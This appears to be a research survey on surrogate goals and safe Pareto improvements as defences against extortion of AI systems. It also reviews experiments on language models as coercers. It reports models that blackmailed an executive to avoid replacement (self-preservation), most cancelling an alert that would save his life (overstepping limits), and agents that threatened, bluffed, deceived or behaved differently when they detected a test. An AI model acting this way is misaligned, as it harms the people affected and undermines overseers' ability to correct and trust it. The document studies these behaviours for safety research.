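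The surrogate goal also has to be unrelated to what Bob really cares about. If his surrogate goal were preventing fires at animal sanctuaries, Alice could attack both goals at once by burning a sanctuary with the animals inside. Even when the goals are unrelated, she may threaten both to make her threat as large as possible. Baumann therefore suggests that the AI's aversion to a sphere should grow without limit as the sphere gets bigger. Alice could then strengthen her threat by threatening to make a bigger sphere, and would have less reason to threaten animals too.

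Alice also has to believe that the AI cares about the surrogate goal. If she thinks the goal is a ruse, she will threaten the animals instead. Bob is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, because his AI still cares about animals. Once the AI has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, since anyone who learns of the goal can use it for extortion. Baumann thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Future AI systems might also convince each other by letting the other side run an accurate simulation of them.

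Until that is possible, observers have to infer an AI's values largely from what it does. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this creates a tradeoff between convincing observers and saving resources. Alice can tell that an AI cares about animals if it often protects them, but she has no evidence that it minds spheres if it never spends anything to prevent them. The AI could spend a little on preventing spheres to convince her, but this would use some of Bob's resources.

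Baumann's last requirement is that the surrogate goal make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made them less profitable, coercers might punish people for adopting it, and they would have to aim the punishment at something those people already cared about. If it made threats more profitable, Bob would face more of them. A solid platinum sphere of the chosen size would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so Alice's costs would depend on the price of platinum. If platinum became cheap, she would make more threats, and if it became scarce, she would go back to threatening animals. Baumann would prefer a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original one does.

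Redirecting threats is harder when Bob doesn't know how much harm Alice can cause with each unit she spends. Suppose he thinks each unit she spends on cruelty causes a harm he rates at 40, so he makes his AI rate each unit spent on spheres at 40 too. But if she can get animals cheaply and cause a harm of 50 per unit, she will still threaten the animals. If he raises the rating for spheres to 60, she will switch to spheres, but she can then make a larger threat than before with the same spending. Baumann sees this as a trade-off between redirecting threats reliably and keeping a strong bargaining position.

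Redirecting threats is harder when several people care about the same thing, such as animals. If Bob dreads platinum spheres and Carol dreads gold cubes, Alice can frighten only one of them with each object. A threat to animals frightens both, so she may still prefer it. Bob and Carol can avoid this by dreading the same object, but they have to agree on one. Each might also gain by breaking the agreement and choosing something unusual that fewer coercers would threaten.

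Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation Bob would welcome. Bob's AI might disvalue new animal sanctuaries, but only when someone builds one to carry out a threat. Alice would then punish a refusal by building a sanctuary. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle, and an AI that mistook a gift for a threat would oppose projects Bob supports.

### Yudkowsky's decoy

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea independently. His essay on Arbital starts from an AI that acts on V, the function that scores outcomes as human values would. To this he adds a second function, W, under which the worst possible event is that someone writes a particular meaningless string on a piece of paper. The string is the SHA256 hash of "Nopenopenope" plus 17. (A hash is a fixed scramble that a computer calculates from a text.)

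With the decoy in place, an extortionist would threaten to write the string rather than to harm people. If an error reversed the AI's goal, the AI would fill the universe with slips of paper, which Yudkowsky considers no worse than filling it with paperclips.

He then argues that the AI would delete the decoy. Almost nobody would write the string unless the AI minded it, so the AI can best prevent people from writing it by no longer minding it. When it next modified itself or built a successor, it would leave W out, and extortionists would go back to threatening what V disvalues.

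His fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. An AI that deleted its dislike of such an event would no longer prevent it, so it has a reason to keep the dislike. Designers would have to make the dislike weak enough that the AI spends only a little effort preventing the event. That effort might also help with Baumann's credibility problem, because other parties could see the AI spending resources on its surrogate goal.

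Baumann agrees that an AI might remove its surrogate goal, or protect it by adding another one, but he doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. The AI could commit itself not to change its goals again, for example by caring about keeping them unchanged. He admits that nobody knows how to build such a commitment well, and that making the goals impossible to change would be a mistake if the AI later found a good reason to change them. He adds that an agent following updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals. If treating spheres as terrible is the best policy for protecting animals, the agent will follow that policy while still caring only about animals.

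Yudkowsky himself prefers not to give early AI systems a full description of human values, which would leave less for a decoy to protect.

### Cutting off the scale

In *Change utility, reduce extortion*, Stuart Armstrong considers a friendly AI that maximizes a function with no lower limit, which lets a hostile AI threaten it with unlimited harm. His proposal, which he calls a crude hack, is for designers to estimate the worst level the world could realistically reach unless some AI deliberately tried to make things worse, and then have the friendly AI treat everything below that level as equally bad.

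Like any limit on how bad an outcome can be, the cut-off helps against a Pascal's mugger. But unless it is set very close to the present state of the world, it does nothing about a harm that Bob rates at 200, which was enough to make most targets pay.

The cut-off is below anything that would happen by accident, so the AI normally behaves as if it weren't there. But if a hostile AI has already pushed the world down to the cut-off, Bob's AI won't try to stop it from going further. The hostile AI might then do far worse things at no extra risk of resistance. With a surrogate goal, Bob's AI still cares about every additional animal.

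Baumann also credits Armstrong with a more playful solution to reversed goals. An AI could value one excellent outcome at 1, another at −1, and everything else at 0. It would then aim for an excellent outcome whether it maximized or minimized that function, under certain assumptions about what it can bring about.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld later developed surrogate goals into a more general theory. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that want the same desert, which has oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert with an army. If both countries send armies, they fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their commissions' judgement and don't know what they will do.

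The two parliaments could jointly tell their commissions to use no armies. Each country would either claim the desert by sending only its leader or leave it alone. Each parliament would also pay its commission as if two competing claims still caused a war. The table shows the payoffs, with the first country's listed first.

| What the countries do | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use, without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
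|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before under different names, so they should choose in the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both send their leaders, and each country gets 1 instead of losing 3. In every other case the result is unchanged. For example, if each commission would have sent an army a quarter of the time, war would have happened one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know how likely war was to see that the change can't hurt them.

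A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave nobody worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the representatives. First, the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect their choice. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

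Neither parliament should give the new instructions unless the other does too, because a country without an army loses 5 if the other invades. Each can therefore tell its commission to follow the new rules only if the other has given matching instructions, and to send an army otherwise. Neither parliament can then gain by backing out.

Sometimes one side can make a safe improvement alone. In another of their examples, two companies' robots share a resource. The first robot has an incentive to steal it, so the second wastes effort on guarding it. If the first company commits its robot to not stealing, and adjusts the robot's payoffs so that the rest of the game looks the same, the second robot no longer needs to guard the resource and both companies gain. Bob can also adopt a surrogate goal alone, since he can instruct his AI without asking Alice to do anything.

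Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe improvement, under their two assumptions, belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects a fast general method. The problem becomes much easier if the players can create new options with any payoffs that the original game allows. A game may also have several safe improvements, some better for one side and some for the other. Two countries that disagree about which to adopt may adopt none and go to war.

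### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study when each side would want to use such an improvement and what it could expect without agreeing on one. In their model, each player writes a program that can read the other's code before it acts. Unlike the two parliaments, the players estimate what the other side is likely to do and choose whatever seems best on average.

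They give each program a default plan and a second step. The program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful, it proposes a particular outcome that is better for at least one side and worse for neither. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

For example, suppose two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their employers. The first employer values the first slot at 3 and the second at 1, the second employer values them the other way round, and both value a third slot at 1. Each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot, so there is no meeting and both employers get 0. If both assistants have a second step that selects the third slot after such a clash, both employers get 1.

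DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player does at least as well, by its own estimate, with such a second step as without one, provided neither player expects the other to punish it for having one. They also show that each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the worst payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. If both players act on this preference, each is sure to get at least that payoff, even if they have never agreed on a fair division. This partly solves the problem of choosing between improvements.

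When Alice demands 10 units from Bob, nothing is wasted if he pays or if she leaves him alone. The worst of these outcomes for Bob is losing 10 units, and the worst for Alice is gaining nothing. So if Bob refuses, the two programs could settle on an outcome in which he destroys 10 of his own units, Alice gets nothing, and no animals suffer. This gives Bob no more reason to refuse than he had before, because he loses 10 units whether he refuses or pays. If the programs settled on something better for him, he would refuse every time, and Alice would not agree to that. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't guarantee the players anything more.

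Alice gains from this arrangement because she no longer loses 5 units when someone refuses. Her average gain per threat rises from 7 to 8 if the same people keep paying, and threats that used to be unprofitable become worth making. The arrangement removes the harm from a given threat but may lead to more threats, which Baumann's neutrality requirement is meant to avoid.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the conditions for the guarantee in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Both sides must commit at the same time, without treating their own choice as evidence of the other's. Each must be able to verify that the other's commitment is real. Neither may believe that its own willingness to renegotiate will make the other bargain more aggressively. Macé and colleagues think advanced AI systems might be able to verify each other's commitments by checking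 each other's code.

Other work relaxes the need to read code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, such as not taking certain actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies when an outsider who chooses a group's game can tell that one game is better than another without predicting how the group will play either one.

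### Whether targets would become more stubborn

If refusing a threat becomes less dangerous, people may refuse more often. The researcher Vojta Kovařík made this objection in detail in 2021, using the example of a merchant's caravan and the bandits who rob it.

The caravan commits to treating toy guns exactly like real ones, so the bandits switch to toys and nobody gets shot. In Kovařík's figures, a caravan that meets toy guns earns 9 if it resists and 4 if it gives in. Against real guns, it loses 2 by resisting and earns 3 by giving in. Once more than half of the bandits carry toys, a merchant earns more by telling caravans always to resist. The toys then earn the bandits nothing, but the bandits don't go back to real guns, because a caravan that always resists would hurt them in a real fight. In Kovařík's model, they keep the toys or, if they can, give up robbery and become farmers. Bandits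 who can visibly commit beforehand do better by refusing to switch to toys, because merchants then tell their caravans to give in.

The merchants could become tougher without planning to, if those whose caravans resist grow richer and others copy them. Someone who employs an AI negotiator could likewise drift toward tougher models without deciding to. Kovařík concluded that the method works fully only if everyone behaves, outside the threat, as though the method didn't exist. He expected surrogate goals to help in some settings, but not to stop most threats from being carried out.

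Oesterheld replied that he and Baumann already knew about this condition and that it is more realistic than Kovařík suggested. An AI that changes its own goals will make all its later decisions with the new goals, so it has no reason to become more stubborn. People can also meet the condition in a single negotiation by sending lawyers and paying them according to the substitute payoffs. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would earn more by ignoring the plea. Oesterheld admitted that the client might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place.

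Another researcher argued that the merchant should go beyond treating the two kinds of gun alike and commit to having the caravan resist toy guns exactly as often as it would have resisted if there were only real ones. A merchant who later told caravans to be tougher would break that commitment. Kovařík accepted this but couldn't see how a person could make such a promise, because nobody knows what they would have done in a world without toy guns. He thought very advanced AI systems might manage it.

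His objection is therefore strongest where people keep replacing or adjusting the AI systems that bargain for them, and weakest for an AI whose goals are fixed and open to inspection. The bandits' ability to tell merchants apart also matters, because a merchant known for keeping the bargain might face toy guns while others face real ones.

Kovařík wondered why people don't already use such methods if they work. He suggested that perhaps they do, as when two people in a fistfight stop well short of killing each other. He also warned that companies could misuse the technique to avoid costly competition with each other, and their customers would pay higher prices.

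### The 2026 experiment

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments with surrogate goals on actual AI systems, in this case language models, which are trained on text. The surrogate goal is to prevent a threatener from burning their own money. Burning $100 costs a coercer exactly as much as spending $100 on harming someone, which solves much of the problem with platinum prices.

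They built 101 scenarios with the help of the model GPT-4 and then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive entry in its business directory. Each scenario has three versions:

- In the ordinary threat, the coercer will spend money on hurting the target. ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
- In the surrogate threat, the coercer will burn the same amount of money.
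- In the pointless threat, the coercer will spend the money on something that neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers asked the model whether the target should give in, and sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often it would answer yes. They wanted a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one, and to behave the same otherwise.

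They compared four methods. The simplest was a written prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt this one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses to all three kinds of threat. The third split the task into three steps. The model first decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the text with an ordinary threat of the same cost, then responded to the new version without seeing the original. The fourth used the same steps with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

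The reason behind Kovařík's objection is that a model may be less inclined to give in if it knows the threat is only to burn money, since its user won't be harmed. The three-step procedure separates the steps, so the model making the decision doesn't know that the threat is only to burn money.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking was the same across the models Oesterheld and colleagues tested. On ordinary threats, fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left the models' behaviour almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered it. The researchers fine-tuned only one model, GPT-3.5, on about two thirds of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. It learned better from its own earlier answers than from those of the stronger GPT-4, although its own answers never mentioned surrogate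 goals. GPT-3.5 also often refused to do the rewriting step, which left only 55 usable scenarios for the three-step procedure on that model.

An AI that hates money being burned might also behave strangely when nobody is making a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes to protest against capitalism. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning without any threat being made. Some used the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that a model would step in.

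| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, immediate answer | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, reasoning before the answer | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues think a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances. They favour the three-step procedure overall, because a model that detects no threat to burn money answers the original question as usual. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had at most a very small effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but didn't hurt GPT-4's scores.

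The experiment almost failed because of how the models behaved before they were given a surrogate goal. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training text, since someone in a story who threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves unless they get $100 probably has some reason to think the other person would mind. Other models seemed never to give in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to install because they would refuse both kinds anyway.

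The researchers corrected both problems with a long prompt that told the models to ignore silly or empty threats and give in to severe, believable ones. The prompt therefore partly produced the ordinary behaviour that the surrogate goal had to match. A model that still yields to pointless threats is worse off than Bob, since Alice could extract money from it without threatening anything it cares about.

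The experiment used models from 2023 and early 2024, so it provides little evidence about how well today's far more capable systems would follow a simple instruction to adopt a surrogate goal. It also tested only the target's behavior. No coercer in it chose between burning money and causing harm, and in this version a well-informed coercer would have no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, so that coercers prefer to burn money. But a coercer who ignored the surrogate goal would then be refused more often, leading to more of the original harm.

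The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or not. A real business might answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be, or how to translate a threat that would also involve a third party. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues propose measuring how much other agents can extract from an AI with each kind of threat, instead of comparing its responses one by one.

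## Threats made by current AI systems

Oesterheld and colleagues put language models in Bob's position, where they had to decide whether to give in. Other researchers have put them in Alice's position, where they had an opportunity to threaten someone.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and three other institutions, tested 16 language models from several developers. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, describes how each model worked for a fictional company that gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness and let it read and send email. The emails showed that the company was shifting to a global outlook, that it was about to replace the model with an updated version, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was hiding an affair.

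Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers had removed most of the alternatives. The models learned, for example, that the company's decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

A response counted as blackmail only if another model judged it an attempt at blackmail and a program found the right email address and threatening words in it. All 16 models blackmailed Kyle in at least some runs. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 95%.

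The models' written reasoning suggests that their aim was a delay, not Kyle's disgrace. Grok 3 Beta's reasoning described the plan as "risky and unethical" but said it might be the most effective way to postpone the model's deletion. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

Carrying out the threat would have created something Kyle disvalued, but the damage would have been to his own reputation and marriage. That makes it closer to an asset-targeted threat than to Alice's threat to harm animals that Bob doesn't own. Because the researchers scored only the email, their figures don't show whether a real executive would have given in.

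In a more extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life, and most did. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". Cancelling the alert works like brute force rather than a threat, because killing the executive removes the obstacle without needing his agreement. Models that could only send messages used the power to hurt, and most models that could kill him did that instead. A scenario offering both options would better test which they prefer.

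### Later models and variations

Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, ran a simplified version in which a model read a set of emails and responded once instead of acting over several turns. Hryszko counted espionage, sabotage and manipulation as coercive, as well as blackmail. In 200 trials per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved coercively 41.5% of the time, Grok-4 5.5%, Claude Opus 4 2%, and GPT-4o never.

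Hryszko suggests that these rates are lower than in 2025 because developers have since trained against this behaviour, a single response puts less pressure on the model, and the models had different tools and information. The first reason is less convincing for Claude Opus 4, which had already been released when Lynch and colleagues recorded its rate of 96%. The fall in its rate to 2% suggests that small changes to a scenario can matter more than the choice of model.

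Hryszko also varied the model's relationship with its colleagues. Adding a few sentences saying that the team had trusted the model for 18 months and that nobody was testing it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to 19%, although its goal, the emails and the actions open to it were the same. When the model was told instead that colleagues doubted AI and would soon review its performance, the rate was 37.5%, not significantly different from the neutral version. In a simple model of bargaining, neither change should matter, because a threat would have the same benefits and drawbacks for the AI as before.

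Giving the models a channel for raising concerns with someone outside the dispute reduced blackmail even more. Hryszko describes a 2025 study by Gomez in which adding this channel cut the blackmail rate across ten models from about 39% to about 1%. But two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, sometimes used sensitive information as leverage even when nobody was about to replace them or change their goals.

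Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes its models' blackmail of people in tests mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. On this account, when Claude could act by sending emails, it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

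The researchers then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4, whose misbehaviour rate initially averaged 22% across three tests, one of which was blackmail. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%, while examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas worked just as well.

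The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the 2025 evaluation. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence of a general change, because Anthropic trained both models on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such scenarios. The newer models' scores are more reassuring, although their training data may include descriptions of the test, which Anthropic published in 2025.

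Models from other developers still misbehave when researchers put them under similar pressure. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 35 scenarios that included misbehaviour other than blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved 62.1% of the time on average, Gemini 3 Flash 54.6%, Grok 4.20 36.3% and DeepSeek-R1 33.1%. GPT models had moderately low rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved. Models usually misbehaved most when they faced both a threat and an opportunity to misbehave, but two small GPT-5.4 models misbehaved when they had only the opportunity.

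### Simulated nuclear crises

The blackmailed executive couldn't hurt the AI in return. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied threats between equals by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Each model had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

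Payne's models had to pick from a list that included nuclear threats, and one of the two countries had a risk-tolerant leader. The set-up therefore encouraged threats but did not require them. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
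|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the highest level.

Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none of them did, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn to escalate than to give in, or that the models treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

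None of the models ever conceded, yet both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games. This fits poorly with the theory that coercers stop making threats once enough targets refuse. But some of these threats may have been meant to deter an attack, not to win a concession. Such a threat succeeds if the opponent holds back, and the models did sometimes reduce their level of violence.

Payne also found that conflicts sped up when both sides believed each other's threats. In the simple model with Alice and Bob, a target who believes a threat is more likely to pay. But Ellsberg had warned that frightening an opponent who can strike back could provoke an attack instead.

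A history of bluffing was also dangerous. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had signalled. Gemini cited this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini's estimate of p, the probability that an opponent will act, was reasonable given the earlier turns but wrong on turn 19. Across its games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those without a deadline and in all of those with one.

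A nuclear threat mainly targets things the opponent holds, such as its people, armies and territory. Carrying it out for real would also cause enormous suffering, but nobody died in the simulation, and the results don't show how much any model minded the deaths it threatened. Human players might not have behaved much better, though Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

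### A negotiation over a meeting

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied an ordinary dispute in which two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time for their users. They told one assistant to coerce the other and gave it tools for applying pressure. When Claude models made explicit threats, they threatened to file a negative review or report about the other assistant. In the comparison runs, the first assistant had instructions to negotiate fairly.

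The assistant got its preferred slot in 53.5% of the runs in which it was told to coerce, compared with 2.7% of the fair runs. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users. That figure is an upper bound, because these runs stopped after eight turns instead of twelve, and some might have ended in a deal with more time.

The researchers scored a preferred slot as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5, and an unfavorable slot or no deal as 0. The average score under coercion was about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 an assistant would get by accepting a compromise every time. The effect of coercion depended on the models involved. It raised the first assistant's score in nine of 18 pairings and lowered it in seven. Most of the breakdowns happened when the other assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

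Lying worked better than threatening. When the researchers told the assistant to deceive, it got its preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended without a deal. This may be because a target who believes a lie doesn't know there is anything to resist, as it would if it recognised a threat.

These figures measure the effect of instructing an AI to coerce, which isn't quite the effect of threats, because some models barely followed the instruction. Across the whole study, Claude Opus 4.6 made an explicit threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs, all of them in the scheduling negotiation. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an assistant would threaten anyone on its own initiative. It does show that a principal who wants to use an AI for coercion can already get results with some models, at least in scheduling negotiations.

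### Telling threats from offers

An AI acting for Bob also has to recognise the threats it receives. If it refuses every conditional proposal, it will lose good trades, and if it accepts every one, Alice can exploit it. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, addresses this problem. Smith and colleagues list the paper as forthcoming and describe it as a study of how AI agents reason about threats and offers, not of how well agents can use them.

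Oesterheld and colleagues' prompt for their models deals with much easier cases. In one of its examples of a threat to ignore, a protestor says they will stop watering their own houseplants unless a manufacturer drops a product. A model that needs to be told to ignore this threat may also struggle to decide whether Alice would have run her farm anyway.

### What a closer test would involve

No model in the blackmail tests, the nuclear crises or the scheduling negotiation threatened to create suffering in order to win a concession from someone who cared about that suffering, and the stakes were fictional or small. These experiments therefore can't show how often an AI would make Alice's kind of threat, but they are relevant to some of the premises behind it.

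The argument assumes that the coercer can find out what its target disvalues. The models in the blackmail tests found the affair in a company's emails and saw how to use it, but the researchers had planted it there, and a secret affair is an obvious weakness. Bob's concern for animals might be just as easy to find in his messages, but an AI would have to realise that it could use harm to a third party as leverage.

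Another premise is that the coercer doesn't mind suffering enough to refrain from causing it. Most models were willing to let an executive die, which is some evidence for this, but they were protecting themselves or their goals in a scenario with few other choices. Alice is bargaining for extra resources and could offer Bob a trade. A closer test would give an AI a target known to care about animals and let it choose between an honest offer, a threat to the target's property and a threat to the animals. Carrying out either threat would have realistic downsides for the AI. The target would also need to be able to refuse, so that researchers could see whether the AI backed down.

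An AI might detect that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real, which suggests that staged tests can underestimate the danger. Smith and colleagues point out that tests could also overestimate it, because a model may be more likely to make threats if it detects that nobody will get hurt.
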